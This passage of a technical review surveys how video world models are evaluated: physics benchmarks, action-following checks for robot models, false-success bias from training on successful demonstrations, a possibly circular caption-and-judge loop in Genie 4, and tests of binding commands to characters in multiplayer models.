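With the plainest prompt, motion often appeared in roughly the right region, but seldom in the right place at the right time. Adjusting the timing helped only a little, so videos running too fast or too slow don't account for most of the mismatch. Wan2.2-A14B had the highest overlaps, at 0.312 in space and 0.080 in space and time combined.

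The researchers conclude that narrating the events helps models more with what happens than with how it happens. The event score rose by 0.132 and the strict overlap by only 0.024. But the two scores use different scales, and their proportional increases were similar, at 68% and 56%. The fullest prompt also omits the masses and friction, so it removes some information while adding other information. The averages alone are therefore weak evidence that narration helps more with what happens than with how.

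The answers to each type of question support the conclusion better. When the prompt narrated the chain, Cosmos3-Nano generated 79% of the events that start or continue a chain, but only 43% of the direct links between events. For example, a domino might fall, as the prompt said it would, without anything having hit it.

The responses to changes were weaker still. The averages below cover all nine models.

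| Change | Average Effect | Best Effect | Best Preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object deleted | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.25 |
| Object moved | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.29 |
| Object resized | 0.033 | 0.055 | 0.30 |
| Mass changed | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.27 |

In one scene, moving a domino should have stopped the chain before it reached a fork, but Wan2.2-A14B's video showed dominoes falling along most of both branches. In another, deleting a support should mainly have affected a platform, but Cosmos3-Nano added many unrelated balls.

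The Preserve scores are harder to interpret. Wan2.2-A14B had the best Preserve score for every kind of change, but its spatial overlap was only 0.312 before any change. A model can't preserve motion it never generated correctly, so low Preserve scores probably reflect poor videos in general as much as side effects of the change. Very low Effect scores also need a baseline from pairs in which only the seed changes.

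The researchers watched 90 of the videos, ten from each model, alongside the simulations to find where each first went wrong. In 43, the first failure was an event that didn't happen or happened incorrectly. In 33, it was an inconsistency in the scene, such as an object that changed shape or multiplied. The researchers regard both kinds, which make up 84.4% of the cases, as failures in what a chain needs before it can propagate. This slightly overstates how early the failures began, because an event missing from the middle of a chain also counts. In only 14 videos was the first failure a wrong causal link, order or ending. The 90 videos cover just four scenes, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the other 46 scenes.

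### Measuring gravity in a generated video

Measuring the physics in each video separates what happens from how it happens more directly. In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 kinds of everyday interaction with set values for gravity, friction and starting speed. They gave ten models a starting frame and a prompt that stated these values. They then reran the simulation with different values until its motion matched the generated video as closely as possible. The best-matching value of gravity, for example, is the gravity that appears to act on the objects in the video.

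When the researchers applied this method to correct videos, the typical error was 3.6% for gravity, 1.4% for friction and 1.1% for speed. The lowest errors for any model were 73.5%, 68.7% and 53.5%, respectively. One MiniMax-H3 video was supposed to show the Moon's gravity, about 1.6 m/s², but its objects moved as if gravity were 11.8 m/s², which is stronger than Earth's. Across the models, the gravity in the prompt had almost no relation to the gravity in the video.

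The event was right much more often than the gravity. Among 2,385 gravity results with both measurements, 929 had the right event but a large error in gravity, while only 48 had the wrong event without a large error in gravity. Some imbalance is inevitable, since a can may fall off a table under a wide range of gravities. But a tester who checks only whether the can falls will miss most errors in how it falls.

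Pairs of events that should have had opposite outcomes were more revealing than single events. In one pair, only the faster of two sliding books should have tipped a can onto a shelf, but a model called PhysAlign left the can on the table at both speeds. The best model got both outcomes right in 42.1% of the pairs that the judge could decide.

The same study gives a good reason not to compare pixels directly with a simulation. A video that just repeated the starting frame scored better than all ten models on three common similarity measures, because most of each picture should stay still.

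It also provides some of the best evidence that training can reduce these failures. Li, Zhang and colleagues further trained two versions of a small Wan 2.2 model on simulated videos of 16 of the interactions and tested them on the other four. Depending on the version and the prompt, the gravity error fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%, and the speed error from 93% to between 13% and 16%. One of the two versions, though, did worse than the original model on three of ten event measures.

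### Changing the view without changing the event

CRONOS, a benchmark by Begiristain and colleagues, uses a simulator to test whether a model generates the same kind of event equally well after a visual change. The researchers rendered its 2,025 videos in Unreal Engine, a program for making realistic games. They combined five scenes, five objects and three appearances, and also used four camera positions except when one object passes behind another.

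Five measures assess how stable the background is, how closely the motion matches the simulation, how stable each object's appearance and 3D shape are, and how physically plausible another model judges the video to be. A video succeeds only if it passes a threshold on all five and no object disappears. The researchers set the thresholds using people's ratings. They also filmed a few similar real events and had seven of the models continue them, with 45 videos each. The table shows the percentage of videos that succeeded.

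| Model | Rendered, one starting frame | Rendered, five starting frames | Real, one starting frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 | 36 | not tested | 16 |
| Wan 2.2 | 20 | not tested | 7 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 19 | 30 | 9 |
| Cosmos2.5, 2 billion parameters | 12 | 23 | 4 |
| Cosmos2.5, 14 billion parameters | 8 | 14 | not tested |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 6 | not tested | 2 |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 2 | not tested | 0 |
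| MAGI-1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

All three Cosmos models did considerably better when given five starting frames, which show how fast an object is moving. More parameters didn't help, at least within Cosmos2.5. HunyuanVideo 1.5 had the lowest score for physical plausibility even though it kept its backgrounds fairly stable.

The models with higher success rates were generally less sensitive to changes, but MiniMax-H3 was an exception. In collisions, moving the camera changed the quality of its videos about 1.5 times as much as a new seed typically does, compared with 0.6 times for a new colour. A company that trains a robot in such a model should therefore test the model from the robot's camera position.

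Begiristain and colleagues conclude from the real recordings that the gap between rendered and real scenes is small. The models rank in nearly the same order on both and fail in similar ways. But success rates on real footage were less than half those on rendered scenes, and MiniMax-H3's plausibility score fell from 0.91 to 0.58. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few videos. Still, rendered scenes seem safer for comparing models than for predicting how often one will succeed in a real kitchen.

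### When the simulator's answer isn't the only right one

Several of CausalCascade's scenes are Galton boards, in which a ball bounces down through rows of pegs. Suppose each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position by five. An error of 0.1 millimetres, too small to see in the starting frame, grows to 62.5 millimetres after four bounces:

0.1 mm × 5⁴ = 62.5 mm

The ball may end up on either side of the board, and both paths are physically correct. CausalCascade has only one simulation of each scene, so a video that shows the other path gets a low overlap score. Nobody knows how high a perfect model would score. Physics-IQ avoids this problem by filming every event twice.

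This objection applies more to the overlap scores than to the failures the researchers saw. In 51 of the 90 videos they watched, something moved without a cause, which a small difference in starting position would not explain.

The remedy is to run the simulator several times, with small changes to whatever the starting frame doesn't determine. CRONOS simulates each event three times, with a low, medium and high value for the mass, bounciness or friction, and compares each video with the closest simulation. A paired test should compare both videos with simulations that use the same hidden value. Otherwise a model could pass by treating a ball as heavy in one video and light in the other. If the simulations of an event have different outcomes, that event is better left out of the score.

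CausalCascade can convey mass only through the prompt, so its mass scores may be low partly because text is a weak control. That can't be the whole explanation, because the average Effect was almost as low when objects were deleted, moved or resized, and those changes were visible in the starting frame.

*GeoFlip Preview* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided both difficulties. In each of its 482 pairs of simulated scenes, the prompt stays the same and a visible change in shape or position reverses the outcome. For instance, an object that sticks out 0.39 metres over the edge of a table stays put, while one that sticks out 0.79 metres falls. The event score depends only on which outcome a video shows, not on the exact path. Separate scores measure whether the objects stay intact and how closely the video resembles the simulated one.

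Of the 16 models tested, Wan 2.2 did best overall, with 28% of outcomes correct on a measure that gives each possible outcome equal weight. In a task with two outcomes, a model that always clearly showed the same one would get 50%. Many videos therefore probably showed neither outcome clearly enough to count. Performance also varied with the kind of scene. LingBot-World-Fast scored 64.5% on whether objects stay supported. In one pair of scenes, it correctly showed a stack of blocks standing in the first and collapsing in the second, where the top block had moved by 18 centimetres.

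The simulator can also be wrong. *GAUGE* (2026) compared physics engines with repeated real-world measurements in 22 groups of tasks involving rigid objects, cables, textiles and soft objects. The engines' accuracy depended strongly on the material. Li, Liu and colleagues checked their simulations by repeating them independently and with smaller time steps, which catches calculation errors but not a wrong value for friction.

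Checking simulations against real events matters more as simulated tests spread to materials that are harder to simulate. In *VideoPhysEdit* (2026), a model receives a whole video and has to redo it to reflect a physical change to rigid objects, and the simulator supplies the correct new version. *PhyCoVE* (2026) extends this kind of test to elastic objects and fluids. A tester using a simulated spill as the right answer should first compare it with a few real spills.

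CausalCascade, CRONOS, *PhysResponse* and *GeoFlip Preview* included no closed commercial systems such as Veo or Genie 4. Begiristain and colleagues left these out because outsiders can't reproduce results from a model that its owner may change. But the closed models did much better than the open ones in Cai and colleagues' paired tests of driving and robot scenes, so the low scores here may not apply to them. Outsiders could check this on any service that accepts a starting image and a prompt.

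## Testing whether the model follows the action or the expected result

When a robot world model shows an arm picking up a cup, it may be following the commands it received, or it may be showing what arms in its training footage nearly always do with a cup in front of them. Commands that would pick up the cup lead to the same video either way, so a tester has to send some commands that should lead to a different result.

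### Five checks on the controls

Suppose a model takes one command per frame, which tells a gripper how far to move and whether to close. In the starting frame, the gripper is 20 centimetres to the left of a cup. The checks below are best run in order, because failing an early one will make the later results confusing.

| Check | What the tester sends | What the video should show |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Zero movement in every frame | The gripper stays where it is |
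| Reversed action | 20 cm to the left instead of the right | The gripper moves away from the cup |
| Shuffled actions | The right commands in the wrong order, or commands from another recording | The gripper follows the new commands and usually misses the cup |
| Rare action | Stop halfway and rise | The gripper rises without the cup |
| Failing action | Close 3 cm to the side of the cup | The gripper closes on air and the cup stays on the table |

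Even the first check can expose a problem. DreamDojo, for example, tends to move the robot when the command is zero. But the tester has to know what zero means for that robot. Some robots receive target positions instead of movements, so a zero could send the arm across the table, and holding it still requires repeating its current position. Leaving the command out is a different test, because the model then has to predict what the robot will do, and it would be reasonable to predict that the robot reaches for the cup.

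A tester can also send an action followed by its reverse. If the gripper moves right, knocks the cup over and moves back, the gripper should end where it started, but the cup should stay on its side. If the cup stands up again, the model is responding to the reverse command by rewinding the video.

When the tester shuffles the order of movement commands, the last frame can be misleading, because a gripper that meets no obstacle ends up in the same place whether it first moves right or first moves down. The tester should therefore compare the gripper's path and the moment when it closes. The tester can also substitute commands from another recording and measure how far the generated gripper is from its true position. If the average error is 1.0 cm with the right commands and only 1.2 cm with the substituted ones, most of the model's accuracy comes from the scene rather than the commands.

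An action can be common in general but rare in a particular situation. Robots often stop, for example, but seldom halfway to a cup. The models that Kang and colleagues trained tended to copy the nearest example from their training footage, and a model that does the same might treat an unusual command as the most similar common one. Testers can therefore count how often each command occurs in similar scenes and check whether the model's error grows as the commands get rarer.

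### Recovering the action from the video

Watching hundreds of videos to check whether the gripper moved correctly is slow. An inverse-dynamics model can automate this by estimating the command that connects two successive frames. It resembles the inverse model used for latent actions, but it trains on recorded commands, so its estimates can be in centimetres. Alternatively, a tracker can follow points on the gripper and use the camera's position to calculate how far they moved. With either method, the tester compares the estimated movement with the original command. The tester first needs to check the method on real recordings, because an average error of 0.6 cm in generated videos means little if the method is already off by 0.5 cm on real ones.

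A good action-recovery score shows only that the arm moved as commanded. If the gripper closes 3 cm to the side of the cup and the cup rises with it anyway, the recovered action still matches the command, even though the cup should not have risen. The tester therefore has to track the cup as well.

Correct videos can also get bad scores. An arm that is already pressing on the table can't move down another 2 cm when commanded to, so a correct video shows no movement, and the recovered movement of zero doesn't match the command. A weak grip and a firm one may look identical until the cup slips, so the grip command may be hard to recover from a correct video.

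An inverse-dynamics model may also have learned mainly from successful demonstrations. It might then infer a proper grasp because a cup is nearby, even if the fingers missed it. Testing the model on real recordings of failed attempts can reveal this error. A tracker doesn't have that problem, but it can lose the gripper when an object hides it or when the generated fingers change shape.

### Why a near miss can turn into a success

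Robot datasets consist mostly of completed tasks, partly because the people who assemble them filter out failures. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, suggest that this gives world models a strong expectation of success that can overwhelm the command. They call the result optimism bias and define it as the share of failing actions for which a model shows the task succeeding. Their proposed explanation treats the prediction as a product of two factors:

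p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_scene(video | scene) × p_action(video | scene, action)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 98 of every 100 clips that start with this cup end with the cup in the gripper. Based on the scene alone, the odds of success are then 49 to 1. If the network treats a 3 cm miss as evidence of 10 to 1 for failure, the odds still favour success by 4.9 to 1, and the model shows success in 83% of rollouts. A 20 cm miss might count as evidence of 1,000 to 1, which would reduce false successes to about 5%. If this explanation is right, near misses should produce the most false successes, and they are also the cases a robot most needs to learn from.

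Unlike in the icy road example, this can happen even when nothing is hidden. The commands are recorded and the cup is visible, but the footage lacks failed attempts from the same starting point. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Models Dream of Success* that if each starting situation occurs with only one action, a model can fit every outcome without learning what a different action would do.

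### Measurements of false success

Yang, Shen and colleagues built their benchmark by taking successful commands for humanoid and two-armed robots and changing them in six ways, while keeping the starting scene the same. The changed commands make the robot grip too weakly, release too early, let the object slip while carrying it, shake at contact, tilt its wrist or overshoot. The researchers tested 12 model configurations and found that optimism bias, in which a model shows success despite a faulty action, was widespread. They also found that larger models didn't reliably follow actions better. A low rate of false success isn't always a good sign, because a model can't show a recognisable success if objects such as cups fall apart in its videos.

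Assuming that a changed command will fail is also risky. Xu and colleagues used the same six kinds of change at several strengths but executed every sequence before labelling it. In their main test, only 484 of the 1,680 changed sequences failed.

The researchers' main experiments used Cosmos Policy, a model that controls a robot and predicts future images. It also gives each action sequence a value, which should be higher when the task will succeed. The researchers counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. They then trained the model further on changed action sequences with verified outcomes, a method they call CureWM. They compared the result with a baseline that had the same amount of extra training on the official data alone. The tests covered four sets of simulated tasks from LIBERO, a robot-learning benchmark, but the changed training sequences came only from the Goal set.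 AUROC is the chance that a random success gets a higher value than a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Task set | Failures predicted as successes, baseline → CureWM | AUROC, baseline → CureWM | Successes predicted as failures, baseline → CureWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
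| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

The baseline couldn't distinguish successes from failures in any of the four sets. On LIBERO-10 it had almost no optimism bias, but only because it gave nearly everything a low value. Anyone who reports a false-success rate should therefore also report how often the model rejects real successes.

CureWM's improvement on the Goal tasks is large, although the 30.2% came from the best of four training runs, which averaged 37.9%. The model could have achieved some of this improvement by learning to recognise changed commands. But when the researchers compared only sequences with the same kind and strength of change, AUROC still rose from 0.537 to 0.714 on average.

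They also tested video predictions for a real robot arm moving a cup. For each failing sequence, they measured whether the predicted image was closer to a recorded success or a recorded failure. The image was closer to the success in 27 of 30 cases for a model with extra training only on successes, compared with 10 and 12 cases for two models trained with CureWM. This measure is less direct than asking people what the video shows, because an image can be closer to a success without clearly showing one.

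*DreamTrue* (2026) reports a similar bias in two-armed tasks. People labelled the outcomes in videos generated from 240 action sequences, and the researchers compared these labels with a physics simulator's results. The line that best fits the baseline model's results is

success rate in the videos = 0.919 × success rate in the simulator + 0.087

A robot policy that succeeds 10% of the time would therefore appear to succeed about 18% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed about 91% of the time. The bias mostly inflates the scores of bad policies, because they have more failures that the model can wrongly show as successes. Further training on counterfactual examples reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

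Success bias isn't inevitable, and a model that learns from failures can predict success rates very well. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes one whose predicted success rates for six policies had a correlation of 0.983 with the real rates, over 90 sessions per policy. But the correlation would be the same if every prediction were ten points too high, and a model can predict the right success rate while getting the kinds of failure wrong. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found that getting the outcomes right didn't guarantee the right failure types or the right boundary between success and failure.

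### Giving more weight to what the action affects

Most of a robot video shows things that hardly change, such as the table and the wall. Ordinary training averages the error over the whole picture, so a model can score well by reproducing the background even if it gets the moment of contact wrong. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAER*, try to correct this with causal action effect reweighting, which gives more weight to the regions where the action changes the model's prediction.

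The method mixes each training clip half and half with random noise. The model then makes two predictions from the same mixture, one with the recorded action and one with the action switched off. S is the size of the difference between the two predictions at each small patch of the video. The training error then becomes

weight of a patch = S for that patch ÷ average S over the clip

training loss = average over all patches of (weight × squared error)

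Suppose a clip has 100 patches. Ten of them cover the gripper and the cup and have an S of 0.9, while the 90 background patches have an S of 0.1. The average is 0.18, so the weights are 5 and about 0.56. The gripper and the cup now receive half of the total weight instead of a tenth. The model also trains without the action on a random 10% of examples, so that it learns to make sensible predictions without it. All patches count equally in these examples, so a patch still gets some training even if the model wrongly finds that the action has no effect there.

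Fang and colleagues compared ordinary training with CAER in four settings, using a 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2. CAER raised the overall score in all four, from 57.7 to 61.8 on LIBERO, from 62.4 to 63.1 on the RoboTwin robot tasks, from 0.641 to 0.661 for camera control, and from 0.742 to 0.775 for animating figures from a series of poses.

These overall scores depend heavily on appearance, and the measures closest to following the action improved less consistently. Trajectory accuracy rose from 0.811 to 0.848 on LIBERO but fell from 0.278 to 0.261 on RoboTwin. In camera control, one measure of how well the camera followed its path fell from 0.621 to 0.547. The gains also depended on the settings. For camera control, five other combinations of noise level and share of examples without actions all scored below ordinary training.

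Fang and colleagues acknowledge that S isn't an interventional quantity in Pearl's sense. The noisy clip still partly shows what happened after the action, so S measures only how much the command adds to that information. It also reflects what the model has linked to the action, rightly or wrongly. If a model shows the cup rising whatever the gripper does, S may be small at the cup, where training is most needed. The method also can't make up for a lack of failed attempts in the footage.

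### The caption loop in Genie 4

In Google DeepMind's robotics demonstration, Genie 4 follows captions that a model called Gemini 4 Argon sends while the simulation is rendering. Gemini can also check the generated frames for success. Hadsell and colleagues mention no motor commands. Genie 3 worked differently when Google tested it with an agent. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* quotes the company as saying, "Genie 3 is not aware of the agent's goal."

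How much the captions reveal about the result matters a great deal, and Google has published a detailed prompt for a similar system. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Argon steered the video generator Gemini Omni through 33 steps, until a pair of robot hands had arranged five Scrabble tiles to spell ARGON. Argon inspected frames from the latest video and wrote the next action. The prompt instructs Argon to "explicitly state which areas of the workspace become empty" after an object moves. This probably helps prevent a copy of the tile from staying behind, and it is a reasonable way to make a video with a planned ending, but it puts the result of the move in the caption. It isn't known whether Genie 4's captions also contain results.

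The Chinese technology site Leiphone infers in *拉爆游戏引擎？* (2026) that the system's evaluation could be circular. The video may show the robot succeeding because the task description calls for success, and Gemini may then classify the attempt as a success based on that video. Leiphone reports no test of this inference. It adds that DeepMind hasn't disclosed how the captions enter the network or whether Gemini uses a fixed procedure to verify events.

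Leiphone's example is a robot arm with a pipette. DeepMind did publish a pipette video, but it presents this as a separate prompt and not as part of the caption loop. A common laboratory plate has 96 wells, with 9 mm between the centres of neighbouring wells. Suppose the pipette is 9 mm too far to the right, above well B5 instead of B4. The loop could then go wrong as follows:

1. The planner writes, "The robot dispenses the liquid into well B4."
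2. The world model shows liquid appearing in B4, although the tip is above B5.
3. The judge sees liquid in B4 and records a success.
4. The planner moves on to the next well, and nobody corrects the position.

The judge has described the video correctly, so a better judge wouldn't solve the problem. If half of 100 dispenses are misaligned and the model fills the intended well in 80% of those cases, the videos show 90 successes where there should be 50, and even a perfect judge would report 90. An imperfect judge could make the count even less accurate. *RoboWorld* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-4o rated a task as completed or nearly completed although the scene had hardly changed.

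In the catch-tray experiment by Li and colleagues, naming the result made it far more common, which makes the concern more credible. However, the loop may also catch some mistakes. If Genie 4 shows the robot dropping a tile, Gemini can detect the drop and change the plan. That may be good enough for practising the order of steps in a task, even if the model makes grasping too easy.

An outsider can test for the problem by giving Genie 4 a starting image and varying both the pipette's position and the caption.

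| | "The robot presses the plunger" | "The liquid fills well B4" |
|---|---|---|
| Tip above B4 | B4 should fill | B4 should fill |
| Tip above B5 | B5 should fill | B5 should fill unless the robot first moves the tip |

If B4 fills in the bottom right case but not in the bottom left, the caption is determining the result. If B4 fills in both, the model may be following an expectation from its training footage, or it may be bad at locating the tip. As in other paired tests, each case needs several seeds.

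### Breaking the loop

Captions, like the prompts in a paired test, should leave out the result. "The gripper closes and rises 10 cm" works better than "the robot picks up the cup" because the first caption would still be true if the gripper missed. This prevents the caption from determining the result, but it doesn't remove a success bias that comes from the footage.

Removing that bias takes failed attempts that match successful ones up to the point where the actions differ. For CureWM, Xu and colleagues took a successful demonstration, kept its commands unchanged up to a chosen moment, altered the rest and executed the new sequence. They compared these altered demonstrations with an equal number of failures from a robot policy's ordinary attempts. The average difference between the values of successful and failing actions was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the ordinary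 failures. The ordinary failures probably produced a smaller difference because they often begin in different situations from the successes, so the model can learn which situations go badly without learning which actions do.

This training can weaken the robot's ordinary skills when the same network also controls the robot. In simulated kitchen tasks, a version trained for 5,000 steps with changed grasps opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, compared with 28 for the original. After 20,000 steps, it had recovered to 26. Developers should therefore retest the robot's ordinary skills after training on failures.

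The judge also needs a record of what happened that doesn't come from the generated frames. Wang, Liu and colleagues recommend checking predictions through simulation, physical execution or explicit constraints. For the pipette, a physics engine could simulate the same movements and record how much liquid each well contains. Leiphone suggests an independent rule checker for board games, but warns that a checker can inherit the world model's errors if it relies on the generated scene.

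Google already has some of what this would take. Rao reports that Argon built a model of a pedal bin in the physics engine MuJoCo, so that a four-legged robot could practise before stepping on the real pedal. An engine like this could calculate where the liquid lands from the position of the pipette, regardless of the planned result. But a caption such as "dispense into B4" doesn't include the position of the tip, so the planner would also have to send the robot's actual movements.

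## Assigning outcomes to actions when several characters act

When a robot arm works alone at a table, it is fairly easy to tell which commands should have produced a movement. Suppose instead that two fighters face each other. A tester commands fighter A to punch, and fighter B falls over. The video looks right, but the punch may not have caused the fall as it seems to:

- The command may have reached the wrong fighter, so that B swung, missed and overbalanced.
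- A may have punched as commanded while B fell for another reason, for example because fighters in the training footage often fall at about this point.
- B, whom nobody was controlling, may have tried to duck and slipped. The fall then depends on the model's guess about how B would react as well as on the physics of the punch.

Google DeepMind (2025) listed interactions between multiple independent agents among Genie 3's limitations, calling them "still an ongoing research challenge". The company repeats this limitation on its Genie 4 product page and adds interactions with users. It also noted that the agent a Genie 3 user controls does not necessarily perform the events the user types in. If someone types "the guard falls over" while walking into the guard, the video can't show which input caused the fall.

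### Sending each command to the right character

Action binding means applying each control signal to the character it was meant for. Text prompts can fail at this even in very simple scenes. In *ActionParty*, Pondaven, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted video generators to move a red triangle and a blue square on a plain background through four pairs of moves, beginning with the triangle moving right and the square moving up. Even Google's Veo 3 struggled, and the failures were worse when the prompt described several moves in sequence. The scene has no hidden causes and hardly any physics, so the difficulty must lie in matching the moves to the shapes. Pondaven, Wu and colleagues connect it to a known weakness of diffusion models, which often ignore or merge some instructions when given several at once.

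Their own model, ActionParty, adds a token for each character that holds the character's position in the picture. It predicts the next positions together with the next frame:

next frame, next positions = f(past frames, past positions, everyone's actions)

The tokens exchange information through attention, the operation by which each token in a transformer draws on others. Masks block attention between chosen tokens, and ActionParty uses two of them along with a position bias:

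- The first mask lets a character's token draw only on that character's own actions.
- The second lets it draw on the picture but not on the other characters' tokens. The picture can draw on all of them.
- The position bias marks each token with the place where its character was one frame earlier, which directs the token to that part of the picture.

A conventional game engine works in a similar order, updating each character and then drawing the scene. The user has to supply the starting positions because nothing else distinguishes two characters that look the same.

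Pondaven and colleagues trained ActionParty on 2,000 videos from each of 46 two-dimensional games, with up to seven players. The command "forward" moves a character one step in the direction it is facing, so the model must infer that direction from the picture. To test the model, programs located every character in successive frames, classified its movement as left, right, up, down or none, and compared this with the command. For commands such as firing a beam, another measure checked whether the area around the character changed as it should.

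| Model | Movements that match the command | Characters still there at the end | Correct effects of "interact" commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActionParty | 77.9% | 90.3% | 77.4% |
| Same base model, actions given as text | 15.8% | 66.8% | 32.6% |
| Same base model, no actions given | 6.5% | 57.1% | 34.6% |
| Wan 2.1 with 14 billion parameters, prompted with text | 2.7% | 42.2% | not measured |

The version that received text had the same information as ActionParty, including every starting position and every move. It did acceptably on the first step but lost track of the characters once they left their starting positions. In the last column, a model that received no actions still got about a third of the effects right, slightly more than the text version, so ActionParty's 77.4% should be compared with about 35%, not zero.

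ActionParty's movements were no less accurate in games with more players. It scored 78.1% with two or three players and 79.7% with six or seven, although only five games had six or seven players.

In a smaller experiment with one two-player game, the full model reached 87.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 58.0% when the characters' tokens could draw on each other, to 5.2% without the mask on actions, and to 3.2% without the position bias. Extra tokens therefore help little unless each one is tied to one set of commands and one place in the picture.

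Identifying characters by position suits these games because two characters can't occupy the same tile. It would be harder with wrestlers or people who walk behind one another. In longer runs of 20 steps, the predicted positions also began to drift away from the characters.

The accuracy figure doesn't show whether a failed command moved the wrong character or moved no one. A tester can find out by commanding one character at a time and recording who moves. If B steps left whenever A should, the model has a binding problem. If nobody moves, the command is having no effect, and better binding may not help.

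### Giving each player a separate view

Other multiplayer models generate a separate video for each player, from that player's point of view. Pondaven and colleagues say that modelling each view individually makes binding trivial, because each set of commands belongs to one video. The drawback is that every additional player requires another whole video. By contrast, ActionParty's tokens for seven players add only 6% to the length of the sequence it processes.

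Separate views make it easy to apply a player's commands to that player's own camera and movements, but not to show what those commands do to someone else. If A punches B, the punch has to appear in B's video as well, so the model must still attribute the punch to A.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiWorld*, illustrate the difficulty with what they call "mirror actions". In one case player 1 moves left and player 2 moves right, and in the other they do the reverse. If a model simply adds the two action codes together, it can't tell these cases apart:

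left + right = right + left

MultiWorld therefore gives each player an identity embedding. It rotates each action code by angles that depend on the player's number, written R₁ and R₂ here, before combining the codes:

R₁(left) + R₂(right) ≠ R₁(right) + R₂(left)

The rotation has to be large enough to distinguish the players, and a setting called the base frequency controls its size. At a base frequency of 10,000, which is common in language models, the codes of neighbouring players differ by only about half a degree in the middle of their frequency range, compared with about 13 degrees at 20, the value Wu and colleagues chose. MultiWorld also learns to give more weight to moving players than to stationary ones.

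Wu and colleagues measured action following with an inverse-dynamics model. In the two-player game *It Takes Two*, the inferred commands were right 89.8% of the time for MultiWorld and 88.4% for a basic version that treated each view independently. The gain is small, but an average over all commands is a poor test of binding. If two players press the same keys in 80% of frames, a model that always swaps their commands would still be right in those frames. A separate score for the frames in which the players' commands differ would be a better test.

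In *MIRA*, Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) built a model of four-player matches in Rocket League, a football video game played with cars. The model stacks the four players' views into one picture and lists their commands in the same order. Every view receives all four sets of commands, so the model has to learn which commands affect which view. Hu and colleagues warn that a multiplayer model can attribute an action to the wrong player, ignore a player altogether or mix up the effects of several players.

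Their measure of action following compares two kinds of video. A detector looks for key presses in the generated video and in a real clip that has only been compressed and decompressed:

action recoverability ratio = detection score on the generated video ÷ detection score on the real clip

A ratio of 1 means that the commands are as easy to recognise in the generated video as in the real video. A version with one billion parameters scored 0.91, and ranking models by this ratio gave almost the same order as human ratings. But Hu and colleagues measured the ratio on the single-player model, so it doesn't show whether the four-player model mixes up the players.

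In about forty minutes of human play, the finished model produced roughly 80 boosts and 30 jumps that nobody had commanded. The clearest cases came at kick-off, when the bots in the training data almost always boost towards the ball. The model's cars do the same even when the player holds back. A ball that nobody touches also tends to start rolling towards a goal. These errors are rare, but they matter for attribution because a player could get credit for a goal that no command produced. However, the model keeps the cars still when nobody presses anything, although the training data contain no scene in which every car is stationary.

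Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of binding in *PAWA*. Their Minecraft model generates an ordinary view and a panorama for each player. It identifies players by codes that are reassigned at random in every training example, so it can't learn that a certain code always belongs to a certain character. The researchers estimated how the camera turned in each generated view and checked which player's commands best explained the turning. They counted a player as correctly bound if that player's own commands were the best match.

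| Players | Guessing | Recorded videos | PAWA | Faster version of PAWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 98% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 26% | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| 8 | 13% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| 16 | 6% | 86% | 83% | 73% |

In the recorded videos, where the binding is certainly right, the method succeeds only 86% of the time with 16 players. PAWA's 83% is therefore close to the best score one could expect.

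The model might still get a good score by predicting from the starting picture which way a player is about to turn, without using the commands. To test this, Yang and colleagues swapped the commands of two players and left everything else the same. In 95% of the swapped views, the camera followed the new commands. Because this is an intervention, the result is much stronger evidence than a match between the commands and the video.

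In two-player scenes with a lot of interaction, PAWA's average error in how far the cameras turned was 4.8 degrees per half second, compared with 8.4 for the best version of the Gamma-World model, 13.1 for Solaris and 13.9 for MultiWorld. This comparison doesn't isolate binding, because only PAWA received panoramas at the start and MultiWorld had to work with translated commands.

Turning one's own camera is also the easiest action to match to its outcome. A player's view of another player is much less reliable. In the last few seconds of 12-second rollouts, Gamma-World, Solaris and MultiWorld showed the other player no more accurately than a frozen copy of the first frame. PAWA did better than the frozen copy, but it too got worse over time.

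*Population-Scalable Multi-Agent World Modeling across Scene Geometries* (2026) measures how one player's position, movement and pose appear in another player's view. However, its test supplies the players' recorded movements instead of having the model predict them, and it doesn't detect events such as jumping or firing. Checking whether one player's shot hit another requires a further test that scores the hit.

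### Running every combination of actions

Even if every command reaches the right character, the outcome may have several causes. Wu and colleagues show a generated scene in which one player pushes a large board while another pulls it. The board moves as expected, but this video can't show whether it would have moved if only one player, or neither, had acted.

A tester can answer such questions with a factorial test, which runs every combination of the actions. Suppose that in the fight, A either punches or idles, and B either stays or retreats. The tester controls both fighters and generates 100 rollouts of each combination from the same starting frame. The invented percentages below show how often B falls.

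| | B stays | B retreats |
|---|---|---|
| A punches | 80% | 10% |
| A idles | 15% | 5% |
| Effect of the punch | 65 points | 5 points |

The punch raises the chance of a fall by 80 − 15 = 65 percentage points if B stays, but by only 10 − 5 = 5 points if B retreats. The difference between these effects is called the interaction:

65 − 5 = 60 points

With 100 rollouts per combination, the 95% interval for the interaction runs from about 47 to 73 points. The interaction should be large here, since a punch should only knock down someone within reach. Another model might have learned only that punches and falls go together, and B might then fall after a punch in 80% of rollouts when staying and 70% when retreating. A tester who tried the punch only with B standing still would give both models the same score.

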